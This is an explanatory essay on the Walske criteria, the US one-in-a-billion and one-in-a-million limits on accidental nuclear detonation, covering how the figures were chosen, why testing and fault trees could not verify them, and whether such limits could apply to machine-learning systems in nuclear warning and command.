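# Numerical safety limits for nuclear weapons and whether machine-learning systems could meet them

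## What the two limits say and the terms needed to read them

The United States sets two limits on the chance that one of its nuclear weapons will explode by accident. Under ordinary conditions of storage, transport and readiness, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. If the weapon is in a fire, crash or other accident, the chance must not exceed one in a million for that accident. Both limits date from a letter of 14 March 1968 by Carl Walske, and engineers call them the Walske criteria. Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which was the Defense Department's channel to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then responsible for developing and producing the weapons. The Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program*, dated 5 August 2026, keeps both figures for new and refurbished weapons.

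Numerical limits like these appeal to anyone who has to approve a dangerous system, which could include machine-learning software for nuclear command, control or warning. The limits cover much less than the summary above suggests, and whether they can apply to such software depends on what they cover.

The limits forbid a premature nuclear detonation, meaning one that happens before the weapon has received its intended arming and firing signals. The Department of Energy defines a detonation as a nuclear energy release equal to at least four pounds of TNT within about a microsecond. That is tiny for a nuclear weapon, so the limits rule out even a fizzle. They do not rule out a chemical explosion that scatters plutonium without a nuclear detonation, as happened in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968.

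### The parts of a weapon that matter here

The first stage of a modern nuclear weapon has a pit of plutonium or enriched uranium at its centre, surrounded by chemical high explosive. An electrical system arms the weapon, times the firing and sends current to detonators, which set off the explosive so that it crushes the pit evenly from all sides. An accident can set off the explosive in two ways. Stray electricity or a failed switch may fire the detonators just as a real order would, or heat or impact may set off the explosive directly, most likely at a single point. The Walske criteria as first written cover the electrical route, and a companion rule on one-point safety covers the other.

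Early weapons had a much simpler safeguard. Their nuclear material came in a removable capsule. Crews kept it apart from the bomb in a container called a birdcage and usually inserted it in the bomb bay during flight. A bomb without its capsule could burn or blow itself apart without producing a nuclear yield. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) calls this control absolute, not probabilistic, except against deliberate unauthorized action. (Sandia is the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical and safety systems.) Some later capsule weapons had a motor-driven mechanism that could insert the material in flight, and Stevens credits those with only a high degree of safety.

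By the late 1950s designers had moved to sealed pits, which the factory permanently encloses in the explosive. This used scarce nuclear material more efficiently and cut the time needed to prepare a strike. It also made missile warheads practical because, as Wolfgang (2012) points out in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, nobody can realistically insert a capsule into a warhead in flight. But with sealed pits, every weapon contained everything needed for a nuclear explosion at all times. Safety now depended on switches and sensors that might fail, so designers had to ask how often they might do so.

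### The wording of 1968

Walske wrote one set of paragraphs for bombs and another for missile warheads. The warhead version, which Stevens reprints, limits the probability of a premature nuclear detonation "due to warhead component malfunctions", whether or not the warhead is attached to its missile, and "in the absence of any input signals" apart from specified ones such as monitoring signals. The probability may not exceed:

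- 1 in 10⁹ per warhead lifetime, before launch, in normal environments;
- 1 in 10⁶ per warhead exposure or accident, before launch, in abnormal environments;
- 1 in 10⁴ after launch and before the warhead receives its final arming signal.

The words about component malfunctions specify a cause. They cover a switch that jams closed in a crash or a circuit board that melts and shorts in a fire. On a plain reading, they do not cover a technician connecting sound parts wrongly, because no component has malfunctioned. The Department of Energy has since dropped the phrase, and its current text limits premature detonation without specifying a cause. That wording is broader, but in practice the department deals with human error mainly through other standards, which contain no numbers.

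The condition about input signals can be hard to apply. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, describes sealed-pit bombs whose "ready/safe" switch ran on a small motor, powered by a 28-volt signal from the aircraft. In an accident, a loose wire could supply the same 28 volts. The 1968 wording doesn't settle whether that would be an input signal, which would put the case outside the limit, or part of the accident, which would keep it inside. The current text is clearer. It applies until the weapon receives its "enabling input stimuli", the particular signals or physical conditions that operate its safety devices, so stray power takes a case outside the limit only if it reproduces one of them. Project officers from the two departments approve those stimuli for each weapon during development.

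The first two limits, one in a billion and one in a million, apply only "before launch". For bombs, Walske instead set the cutoff at the prearm signal, which a weapon must receive before final arming and firing. Wolfgang treats launch and the prearm signal as equivalent because a warhead's prearm signal was the physical acceleration of launch.

The third limit applies to a warhead from then on. People who quote the Walske criteria, including Wolfgang and Weaver, usually leave it out. It is a hundred times looser than the accident limit and addresses a different worry, that a weapon detonating early on its way to the target may destroy the aircraft that released it or fall on friendly forces. Stevens traces this concern back to the bombs of the early stockpile. Walske's text gives no unit for the figure, though "per launch" is the natural reading, and describes it as a minimum that might need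 supplementing for particular weapons. The 2026 order's list of detonation limits has no counterpart to it.

### Normal and abnormal environments

Officially, an environment is normal if the weapon must still work afterwards and abnormal if it need not, however likely either is. Designers have to preserve the weapon's full reliability in a normal environment, but in an abnormal one they may let it fail, even beyond repair, provided that it gives no nuclear yield.

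*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, gives examples of normal and abnormal conditions. Normal conditions may include temperatures from minus 180 to plus 155 degrees Fahrenheit, a force of 10 g at missile launch, and the shock of a container dropping up to two inches. Abnormal conditions include an aircraft crash, a lightning strike, a fire aboard a ship, and a bullet impact.

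The list for any given weapon is in two documents: its military characteristics, which set out the requirements it must meet, and its stockpile-to-target sequence, which sets out the conditions it may encounter between storage and use. The 1968 limits refer to environments "described in" the second document, so they do not cover an accident that nobody thought to describe. Such an accident happened in 1964, when a runway crash exposed bombs to severe cold and then to intense fire, which, according to Wolfgang, their designers had not anticipated. The present wording is broader and refers to any "credible" accident, but the reliability of the one-in-a-million limit still depends on how well someone judges which accidents are credible.

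### Human action

If a crew member sends the prearm signal by mistake, the weapon has still received a genuine input, so the first two limits don't cover what happens next. This was a real concern with the older ready/safe switches. Weaver notes that a crew member could enable one by bumping the control, or by playing with it when bored.

The Department of Energy has a different kind of rule for errors during its own handling of weapons. For each credible sequence of events that could end in a detonation, it requires one "positive measure" that interrupts the sequence and a second, independent one in case the first fails. A positive measure can be a design feature, an equipment restraint, a procedure or a safety rule. Evaluators judge whether the measures are adequate, and no one has to provide a probability. In its order, the department acknowledges that the word "prevent" implies an assurance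 nobody can guarantee.

The numerical limits apply even less to deliberate acts. A 1996 Department of Defense manual sets quantifiable criteria only for premature detonation and one-point safety, and the department analyzes unauthorized launch separately. Measures that stop unauthorized people from using a weapon are called use control. Stevens writes that specialists address the risk of unauthorized use through threat scenarios, which they cannot meaningfully express as probabilities.

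If a president orders a launch because of a false warning, the order is still properly authorized. The crews send the right signals and the weapon works as designed, so the detonation is by definition not premature.

### "Per lifetime" and "per accident"

A probability needs an exposure unit, which is what it is counted per, such as a weapon or a year. According to Weaver, before 1968 nobody could be sure whether a stated figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Agencies also accounted for accidents differently. Some calculated the probability of a nuclear yield given that an accident had already happened. Others multiplied that probability by the chance of the accident, which makes the same weapon look far safer.

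Walske's accident limit takes the first approach. It is a conditional probability, the chance of a detonation given that the accident has occurred:

P(detonation | accident) ≤ 10⁻⁶

The accident limit applies to the chance that a weapon detonates if a crash happens, so designers can't count a low crash rate toward meeting it. If the Air Force stopped flying with nuclear weapons aboard, the country would be safer, but a bomb with a one-in-a-thousand chance of detonating in a crash would still fail the limit.

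The lifetime limit caps the chance that a weapon ever goes off during ordinary storage, handling and transport. Every weapon goes through these, so this limit needs no "given". It allows one in a billion for the weapon's whole life, however long that is. Wolfgang puts a weapon system's life at up to 30 years or more. Over 30 years, one in a billion averages about 3 in 100 billion a year, and over 60 years it averages half that. By contrast, the accident limit allows one in a million for each new accident.

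To get one weapon's total risk before launch, the two have to be put together, and that takes a number which neither limit contains. Let *n* be the average number of accidents a weapon meets in its lifetime. For a weapon that exactly meets both limits, the chance of a premature detonation over its life is then at most about

10⁻⁹ + *n* × 10⁻⁶

The two terms are equal when *n* is one in a thousand. If one weapon in a hundred is in an accident, the second term is 10⁻⁸, ten times the first, and the one-in-a-billion figure covers only a small part of the risk. Someone who quotes that figure as the chance that an American weapon will detonate unintentionally is therefore leaving out the risk from accidents.

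### One-point safety

The companion rule went to the Atomic Energy Commission separately, on 3 April 1968. If the high explosive detonates at any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. This too is a conditional probability, since it assumes the explosive has already detonated.

As Stevens states openly, the rule rests on designers' assumption that an accidental detonation of the explosive will begin at a single place. Specialists agreed that the chance of it beginning at two or more places at once was small enough to disregard.

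Since April 1968, the words "any one point" have required a weapon to meet the one-in-a-million limit even at the worst point on its explosive. This ruled out a calculation that the earlier definition allowed. According to Stevens, the chance of a nuclear yield from one particular point was then about 1 in 1,000. One could argue that an accident had perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting the explosion at exactly that point, and multiply the two to reach one in a million. The current order adds that the weapon must meet the limit without help from any safing device.

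The threshold is worth checking in second-hand accounts of the rule. Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?* gives it as four kilotons, which is about two million times too high and would permit an explosion roughly a quarter the size of the one at Hiroshima.

### Why anyone would ask a machine-learning system for such a figure

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, rather than from rules that somebody wrote out as in a conventional program. Its developers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, sometimes billions, and run it on examples while a training procedure alters the numbers until the outputs are good enough. Nobody can read the finished system line by line to see what it will do with a new input. Such a system might distinguish missiles from everything else in sensor readings, or summarise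 intelligence reports for an officer who has minutes to read them.

Errors in that kind of work do their harm before any prearm signal, by misleading the people who might send it, and the Walske criteria do not cover them. The Department of Energy lists software and firmware in weapons and their production under "digital assurance", but it gives no failure probability for them there. Weaver suggests that lessons from weapon safety could apply to command and control, with more fail-safe features and fewer false positives. Asking for a numerical limit is a natural next step. The alternative is to describe the risk in words, and Stevens complains of phrases such as "vanishingly small" and "virtually impossible", which reassure people without committing anyone to anything. An agreed threshold gives an official grounds to reject a system.

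A failure probability shows how often to expect failures only if its exposure unit is stated, such as per reading or per day. A warning system that takes ten thousand readings a day and raises a false alarm once in a million readings will raise one about every hundred days.

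## Choosing the figures: from natural-disaster rates to the 1968 letter

By the mid-1950s the American services were writing probability limits into the requirements for new nuclear weapons, but they had no agreed way of choosing them. One set of requirements allowed a small warhead a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of premature detonation in storage, while another allowed a family of tactical weapons a 1 in 100,000 chance in much the same conditions. Both examples come from *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), by the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the joint organisation that looked after nuclear weapons for all the services. The Project's analysts saw no immediate explanation for such differences and found only one earlier study that might supply a logical basis for the numbers.

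### The Army's comparison with natural disasters

An Army office at Fort Bliss, Texas, issued that study, *Acceptable Military Risks from Accidental Detonation of Atomic Weapons*, in June 1955. No public copy seems to exist, according to a summary published by the Federation of American Scientists, so the method is known only from the Project's description two years later.

The Army analysts started from the major catastrophes in the United States over the previous fifty years. For each one, they estimated the nuclear yield that would have killed as many people or destroyed as much property, and they drew a curve of how often disasters of each size occurred. They reasoned that because the country had survived those disasters, it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate.

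The first two columns below give the Army's proposed peacetime limits, and the other two are calculated from them. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons.

| Yield of weapon | Accidental detonations allowed per year | One every | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.9999 |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 0.00005 | 20,000 years | 0.9995 |
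| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 | 3,300 years | 0.997 |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 0.002 | 500 years | 0.98 |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 0.008 | 125 years | 0.92 |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 0.05 | 20 years | 0.61 |

The Army's peacetime limits would have tolerated about one accidental nuclear explosion for every ten natural disasters of the same size. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project explains that these limits were roughly ten times stricter than a second set, which the Army proposed for wartime. Weaver and others describe the Army as allowing nuclear accidents about as often as comparable natural disasters, which is true only of the wartime limits.

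Even so, the table is more permissive than it looks, because each row is a separate allowance. Together, the rows permit about 0.06 accidental detonations a year, or one every 17 years. The smallest weapons account for five-sixths of that, and without them the total is about one a century.

The top rows also rest on very little evidence. If the peacetime limit for the largest weapons is a tenth of the disaster rate, then the Army estimated that disasters of that size happen once every 10,000 years. Fifty years of records can hardly establish that rate, so the analysts must have extended their curve far beyond the recorded events.

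### From a yearly rate to a limit per weapon

A designer can't do much with a yearly rate for the whole country. The Project therefore converted it into a limit for a single weapon over its time in the stockpile:

P = K × L / N

Here K is the acceptable number of accidents per year for weapons of a given yield, L is the number of years a weapon spends in the stockpile, and N is the number of such weapons. K times L is the number of accidents the country would accept over one weapon lifetime, and dividing by N gives each weapon an equal share of that number.

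The Project assumed an average life of ten years. Censors removed its stockpile numbers from the released copy, so take 1,000 weapons above 10 megatons as an illustration:

P = 10⁻⁵ × 10 / 1,000 = 10⁻⁷

The limit for each weapon is then a 1 in 10 million chance of detonating prematurely during its life. If the country builds another thousand, the limit for each one halves. Keeping the weapons for thirty years triples the lifetime limit, because the permitted yearly rate for the whole country stays the same.

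For most weapons, the final figure depended as much on judgment as on the formula. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project used the Poisson distribution, a standard model of rare independent events, to calculate the chance of going ten years without an accident in each yield range. If the expected number of accidents is K × L, the chance of having none is e^(−K × L). For weapons below one kiloton, this is e^(−0.5), or about 0.6. The analysts thought that was too low, so they tightened the limit for those weapons to 1 in 100,000 per lifetime, which raised the chance to 0.95. They judged 1 in 10 million acceptable for all larger weapons and recommended it as the design goal for every weapon.

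### Human error and weapons on alert

This design goal covered every cause of premature detonation, including handling mistakes, transport accidents and sabotage. A designer controls only some of these, so the Project needed a separate figure for random component failure. To get one, it had to assume how much of the risk came from people.

The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project assumed that human error would cause about ten times as many premature detonations as component failure, though it admitted that this rested on limited knowledge and "educated guesses". It therefore set the limit for component failure at a tenth of the total, or 1 in 100 million per weapon lifetime, and assigned all of that to the warhead. The missile and the equipment connecting it to the warhead might each need the same allowance, which would bring component failures to three-tenths of the total. The Project considered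 this unimportant compared with the uncertainty in all the numbers.

Under the ten-to-one assumption, tightening a component limit does little to improve overall safety. If components contribute a risk of 1 in 100 million and human error 1 in 10 million, making the components ten times safer lowers the total by only about 8 per cent. The Project therefore called for intensive work on human error, including the removal of unnecessary tests and handling.

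The limits were harder to meet for weapons on alert. Sandia's estimates for sealed-pit weapons outside ordinary storage mostly exceeded the formula's limits. The services could insist on safer designs, but the Project feared that this would make weapons less reliable, perhaps even useless. It offered looser limits for cases in which the design goal would make a weapon unusable.

Ready weapons included those loaded on aircraft and missiles on their launchers. To set limits for them, the analysts used the Army's wartime rates, which were ten times the peacetime ones, and assumed that a tenth of the stockpile would be on alert. Each step raised the allowance per weapon tenfold, for a hundredfold increase overall. After further adjustment, the limit for a ready weapon was 1 in 50,000 for yields above 10 kilotons and 1 in 10,000 for yields below that.

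Suppose 100 of the same 1,000 large weapons spend their whole lives on alert. At the limit, those 100 would contribute an expected 0.002 detonations, and the 900 in storage would contribute 0.00009. The 100 on alert would therefore carry more than twenty times the risk of all the others combined, and they would also be the weapons most likely to be on a bomber.

Some of the figures now in circulation come from a step that the Project later corrected. Weaver reports that, for weapons loaded on aircraft, the Project's probabilities of a detonation in each decade were one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100 per cent for an atomic bomb. The 100 per cent figure matches what the full wartime rate implies for weapons below one kiloton. The Project rejected that result and tightened the limit until the chance of an accident-free decade was 0.95. The one-in-five figure matches the result for weapons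 of 10 to 100 kilotons. For weapons in the megaton range, the chance of a detonation in a decade was below one in a hundred.

### What the comparison with disasters leaves out

The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project doubted that people would regard a nuclear accident as they regard a flood. People tend to see natural disasters as tragic but unavoidable, but they would probably blame a nuclear accident on "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists. The resulting political pressure could restrict weapons programmes. The Project conceded that the Army's conversion neglected all this, but used the rates anyway because it knew of nothing more comprehensive.

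The Army's method had a second omission that seems more serious, the chance that someone would mistake an accident for an enemy attack and retaliate. The Project listed this among the possible consequences of an accident, but the Army's method counted only deaths and property damage, and earthquakes carry no such risk. Suppose an accidental detonation had a 1 in 100 chance of setting off a war that killed 100 million people. That would add a million expected deaths to every such accident, far more than a small weapon would kill directly. Both numbers are invented, but the Army's method in effect set the probability of war to zero.

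Martin Hellman of Stanford University wrote the most detailed outside criticism, *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. He calls the 1957 document a Sandia report, though it came from the Project's headquarters at Sandia Base, not from the laboratory. He got a copy from the journalist Eric Schlosser and tried to work out where the Army's table came from.

One test compared the way the limits change with yield to a simple model of destruction. In the model, the radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area grows with the two-thirds power. A weapon ten times more powerful should devastate about 4.6 times the area, so its acceptable accident rate should be lower by the same factor. The Army's rates fall by an average factor of 5.5 for each tenfold increase in yield. Hellman considers the fit good but sees signs of slightly sloppy calculation. The mismatch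 may not mean much, because the Army drew its curve from disaster records, which need not follow the physics of explosions.

Hellman's more striking objection is that the top row implies an absurd death toll. Natural disasters kill roughly 500 Americans a year. If the Army meant accidental detonations of the largest weapons to kill the same number on average, with one detonation every 100,000 years, each would have to kill 50 million people, about a third of the US population at the time.

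The tenfold difference between peacetime and wartime rates greatly weakens this objection. A tenth of the disaster toll is 50 deaths a year, which implies 5 million deaths per detonation. That is very high, but not ridiculous for a weapon above 10 megatons in a large city. The calculation also attributes the whole toll from disasters of every size to a single yield range, whereas the Army's table compared each range with disasters of similar size.

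Hellman's objection to the time period is stronger. The Project gave its assurances for ten years, the assumed life of a weapon, and Hellman thinks this is far too short. For weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons, a 0.92 chance of no accident in ten years becomes 0.67 over fifty. The yearly risk is the same in both cases, but a reader who saw only the ten-year figure might approve a policy they would reject after seeing the fifty-year figure.

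Hellman then applies the standard to deliberate attacks and war, while making clear that this isn't an endorsement of it. If the average death toll is to be no higher than that of natural disasters, a terrorist nuclear explosion that killed 100,000 Americans would be acceptable at most once in 200 years, and a war that killed 100 million at most once in 200,000 years. When Hellman asks people how long deterrence will last before it fails, most say about 100 years, which implies a risk 2,000 times higher than the standard allows. These answers are guesses, but they would have to be too short by a factor of about 2,000 for the risk of war to fall within the limit that the Army proposed for accidents.

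### How the 1968 figures were chosen

In June 1959 the heads of the three weapons laboratories complained to the Atomic Energy Commission about the growing number of numerical requirements. They said the safety section had grown from a single paragraph for one missile warhead to sixteen subparagraphs for another. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) reprints their argument that it was senseless to require a number nobody could ever prove a weapon had met. They proposed to call the number a "design goal" and to judge it by the best calculations available.

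The services kept setting numerical requirements. A typical one from the 1960s, for the W66 antimissile warhead, limited the probability of premature detonation from random component failure to one in a million during storage, transport, handling and maintenance, but gave no unit of exposure. According to Stevens, the missing unit was Walske's concern when the discussions that led to the 1968 letter began in 1967.

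If the figure meant one in a million per weapon, then anyone could multiply it by the number of weapons. Stevens uses a round stockpile of 10,000:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ = 10⁻²

The United States would appear to be accepting a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Stevens writes that nobody in authority could accept that politically.

Walske consulted several Sandia engineers, who explained that they had instead meant one in a million per accident, for one weapon involved in that accident. Walske then suggested separate requirements for accidents and everyday conditions. The everyday figure had to be lower, and the participants settled on one in a billion. Multiplied by 10,000 weapons, this gives a national risk of 1 in 100,000, which Stevens describes as "probably an acceptable level of risk".

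The accident limit was an existing design aim, and Walske added a unit to it. The lifetime limit was derived by working backwards from a national total that officials could defend. In Stevens's account, neither limit depends on natural-disaster rates or on an estimate of how many people a detonation would kill. The figure of 1 in 100,000 also appears at the top of the Army's table, where it is a yearly rate for the largest weapons only, but in 1968 it described the entire stockpile over a weapon lifetime.

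The 1 in 100,000 figure, like the lifetime limit it is based on, excludes accidents. The 1 in 100 figure came from a requirement that did not separate accidents from everyday conditions. Sandia Corporation counted 22 accidents involving stockpile-quality weapons between 1950 and September 1961. At one in a million per accident, 22 accidents contribute 2.2 in 100,000, more than twice the national figure for everyday conditions. The everyday figure also depends on the size of the stockpile. Schlosser, in *Command and Control* (2013), puts the stockpile at about 30,000 weapons, which would raise the everyday figure to 3 in 100,000.

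Walske's new lifetime limit for component malfunctions, one in a billion, was ten times stricter than the matching figure from 1957, 1 in 100 million. The 1957 goal of 1 in 10 million covered all causes, so it isn't directly comparable with Walske's limit. If human error was still ten times as common a cause as component failure, a stockpile that exactly met Walske's limit had an everyday risk of about 1 in 9,000.

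In the covering letter, Walske wrote that he understood from informal discussions with the Commission and the laboratories that the standards would not increase the time or cost of developing weapons. It would help explain this if the people he spoke to believed their designs already complied. About seven weeks later, Del Olson, one of the engineers consulted, briefed officials on the new requirements and, according to Stevens, did not mention their impact on Sandia.

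### The part played by Palomares and Thule

Another account gives more weight to accidents. In January 1966 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and in January 1968 another crashed near Thule in Greenland. According to Schlosser, Walske dealt with the aftermath at Thule, travelled to Denmark, and came to believe that the laboratories' safety standards rested on a questionable use of statistics. The letter followed less than eight weeks after the Thule crash.

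If Stevens is right that the discussions began in 1967, the 1968 Thule crash cannot have started them, though it may well have sped them up. The 1966 Palomares accident could have started them. Weaver credits the two accidents with bringing weapon safety to wide public attention, but traces the new wording to the earlier confusion over exposure units. This is reasonably consistent with Stevens's account.

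Stevens isn't a perfect witness, since he worked in another part of Sandia at the time and doesn't list himself among the engineers whom Walske consulted. The National Security Archive (2022), which obtained the release of his history, values it highly but notes that a complete account would need more from the Defense Department, the Commission's headquarters and the military commands. Still, his version explains the choice of figure. A crash might persuade an official to demand better safety, but it gives no reason to choose one in a billion over one in ten million.

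### When a lower probability is worth buying

The letter didn't settle how to choose such figures in general. Tom Brumleve, another of the engineers consulted, wanted to set a total risk for the nation and divide it among deploying weapons, testing them and using nuclear explosions for civil engineering. Stevens, who took charge of Sandia's new nuclear safety department later in 1968, tried to find a figure for accidents that only scatter plutonium. He commissioned a group to estimate what risk the public would accept. The group concluded that the goal would have to be stricter than weapon designers could tolerate, and Stevens ended the work.

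Plutonium also figured in a later dispute about cost. By the 1990s some officials and scientists wanted to refit submarine warheads with insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. Greg Mello (1995) argued against this in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written for a Californian campaign group. Mello pointed out that money for safety is limited, so a government that pursues the greatest possible safety in one programme will lose lives elsewhere.

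The physicists Steve Fetter and Frank von Hippel made the central calculation. They considered an accident at a submarine base upwind of Seattle in which the explosive in ten warheads detonated and spread plutonium. They estimated about 1,000 eventual cancer deaths and assumed, for the sake of argument, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the accident each year, which gives one expected death a year. Refitting some 3,000 warheads would cost about $1 billion, or on the order of $100 million per death avoided. By comparison, the cost per life saved was about $400,000 for kidney dialysis and between $30,000 and $300,000 for various highway improvements.

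The $100 million figure implies only ten years of benefit. Over thirty years, the cost falls to about $33 million per death prevented, still some eighty times the cost of dialysis. Mello adds that the true cost was higher because the Navy had already made the accident much less likely by loading missiles and warheads separately. The estimate's weak points are the assumed accident rate, which nobody had measured, and the decision to count only cancer deaths, since evacuating and cleaning up part of a city would be expensive even if nobody died.

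Mello makes this argument against one way of reducing plutonium accidents, not against the Walske criteria, but the same reasoning can be applied to them. Suppose that each of 10,000 weapons has a one-in-a-million chance of detonating over its lifetime, and that a detonation kills 100,000 people, which is Hellman's figure for an explosion in part of a large city. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths. Reducing the chance to one in a billion would avoid nearly all of them, and at $400,000 a life that would justify spending about $400 million.

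A further thousandfold reduction, to one in a trillion, would avoid only one expected death. On the same valuation, it would be worth $400,000 for the whole stockpile, or $40 a weapon. Adding the invented 1 in 100 chance of a war that kills 100 million raises this to about $440 a weapon. It would be hard to redesign anything for that amount. The calculation supports stopping near Walske's figure, provided the weapons actually meet it.

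## Why tests and fault trees could not show that a weapon met the limits

Engineers can estimate how often something fails by testing it many times and counting the failures. But if a weapon meets Walske's limits, any affordable series of tests will almost certainly produce no failures. Engineers therefore need to know how much they can conclude from that result.

### What a run of clean tests can show

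Suppose that a weapon has a probability *p* of detonating in a certain kind of accident, and that engineers put *n* weapons through that accident independently. The chance that none of them detonates is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Analysts commonly look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

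*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* tests produce no failures, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is no higher than about 3/*n*, which is called the zero-failure bound. After 300 clean tests, for example, they can reject a failure probability above 1 in 100, but the true figure could still be 1 in 200. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*. If one test fails, the 95 per cent bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

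The last column of the table uses Schlosser's figure of about 30,000 weapons in the American stockpile.

| Failure probability to be shown | Clean tests needed | Tests as a multiple of the stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 100,000 |

Test weapons wouldn't need live nuclear material, but they would need real arming and firing hardware, and the tests would wreck most of it. To confirm the accident limit this way, the country would have to burn or crash a hundred times as many weapons as it has in its stockpile.

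The lifetime limit is even harder to verify, because a single trial is one weapon's entire service life. If all 30,000 weapons served out their lives without a premature detonation, the bound would be 1 in 10,000 per lifetime, which is 100,000 times looser than the limit.

Wolfgang calls a failure probability of one in a million "almost impossible to verify", because the tests would use up far more parts than would be made for the weapons. Wolfgang puts the number of parts needed for testing at tens or hundreds of thousands, but even that is too few for 95 per cent confidence. At that confidence level, a hundred thousand tests without a failure show only that the failure probability is below 3 in 100,000, which is thirty times the limit.

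A weapon may be far safer than any feasible number of tests could establish. But anyone who says it meets the limit must also be relying on other knowledge, such as how the parts work.

The arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble the accidents. Engineers would learn very little from three million identical fuel fires about a bomb that is crushed, then burned, then soaked by fire hoses. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, says designers should assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity can strike together, or one after another in the worst possible order. Some of the specified conditions have no suitable test facility, and the tests would be too expensive anyway. Donnell concludes that no number of destructive tests would be enough, because the range of possible accidents is so uncertain.

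### Building a number from the parts

Engineers could not test whole weapons often enough, so they studied the parts and combined what they knew in a fault tree. This diagram has the unwanted event at the top and the failures that could cause it below. If any one of several failures would be enough to cause the event, their probabilities roughly add, as long as they are small. If several failures must happen together, their probabilities multiply, provided that the failures are independent.

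Take an invented bomb with a single safety switch in front of its firing circuit. For the bomb to detonate in a crash, stray power must reach the switch and the switch must let it through. Suppose the chance of stray power is 1 in 1,000. The crash may jolt the switch closed, or a loose wire may run the motor that closes it, and each of these has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The chance of a detonation is then

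10⁻³ × (10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴) = 2 × 10⁻⁷

The bomb's calculated risk is one-fifth of the accident limit. Showing this by testing whole bombs would take 15 million tests without a failure, but no single input to the calculation would need more than 30,000.

By about 1970 Bell Telephone Laboratories was developing this kind of calculation for Boeing, the Air Force's main contractor for the Minuteman missile, to estimate the risk of an accidental launch. Safety specialists at Sandia had to review elaborate fault trees from defence contractors, and Stevens, who ran their department, was struck by how much the work frustrated them. The contractors usually calculated overall probabilities with two-digit negative exponents, such as 10⁻¹¹. Supporting that figure by direct testing would take 300 billion trials without a failure, and Stevens thought it obvious that no failure data could support such numbers.

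Multiplication easily produces very small probabilities. Four safeguards that each fail once in a thousand times give 10⁻¹² if they are independent. But if each of those four inputs is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten, and all are too optimistic, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 10,000. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, but the answer may still easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Stevens considered this a fundamental weakness of probabilistic risk assessment, which he thought tended not to account properly for how errors build up from one term to the next.

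### Project HOTPOINT

A fault tree is also only as complete as its list of failures. Sandia had a computer program that could in principle generate the list from a circuit, and its engineers tried the program on an imaginary kitchen stove.

The program grew out of work on reliability. In the mid-1960s Sandia was supervising a contract with Mathematica, a firm founded by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, for software that would write and solve probability equations for complicated electrical and mechanical systems. George Ellison began a parallel project inside Sandia and recruited Richard Worrell, a colleague from the University of Oklahoma, to help write the code. For a demonstration, Ellison chose the circuit of an electric stove, which gave Project HOTPOINT its name.

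The program and the computer could produce equations for the stove only after the engineers had heavily simplified the problem. By then, the method was little better than what an experienced reliability engineer could do unaided.

After 1968 the new safety department adapted the program to look for ways a circuit could become dangerous. Its engineers used the stove again because its circuit was unclassified, so an outside contractor could work on it without security procedures. They also considered its switching reasonably similar to that of early nuclear weapons. They ran the program on Sandia's fastest scientific computer, and the preliminary results showed so many possible failure paths that examining them all was impractical. Stevens says this convinced him not to base the safety case on probabilities.

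The number of possible paths grows quickly. A circuit with 30 connection points has 435 pairs of points that might short together, and there are about 13.6 million ways to choose three of those shorts. That count excludes broken wires, jammed switches and the order in which things happen.

HOTPOINT is weaker evidence today than it was then, because computers are much faster and analysts can often discard combinations that need many unlikely failures at once. But to discard them safely, analysts have to know that the failures are unlikely, and Sandia's next experiments undermined that assumption.

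### The charred circuit boards

Designers had long assumed that accident damage would make a weapon's electrical system fail harmlessly. According to Donnell, for example, they expected soldered joints to come apart and break the circuit, and they expected a short circuit to ground to turn the weapon into a dud. Neither assumption had a technical basis, and some short circuits could set off further faults and increase the danger.

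Between 1969 and 1972 the safety department worked with Sandia's materials specialists to learn how heat affects weapon parts. They hoped to write a handbook that designers could use to calculate how a component would behave in an accident, as they could already do for ordinary conditions with existing handbooks. Stevens later called this goal naive. For the first two years they heated bare materials, such as samples of the plastic coating on copper wire. They then spent about eighteen months on complete assemblies, including printed circuit boards embedded in protective plastic.

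Insulating plastic is supposed to stop current from passing between neighbouring conductors. When it gets hot enough without oxygen, as it can deep inside a sealed assembly, it decomposes instead of burning away and leaves a char that conducts electricity. In plots of resistance against temperature, typical insulation entered a zone of low resistance after this irreversible breakdown.

By early 1972 they had enough results to conclude that, within a certain range of temperatures and heating times, they could expect short circuits in every combination of circuit board and plastic they had tested. According to Stevens, this shattered the impression of order that designers got from circuit diagrams, and "unpredictability" became a buzzword at Sandia.

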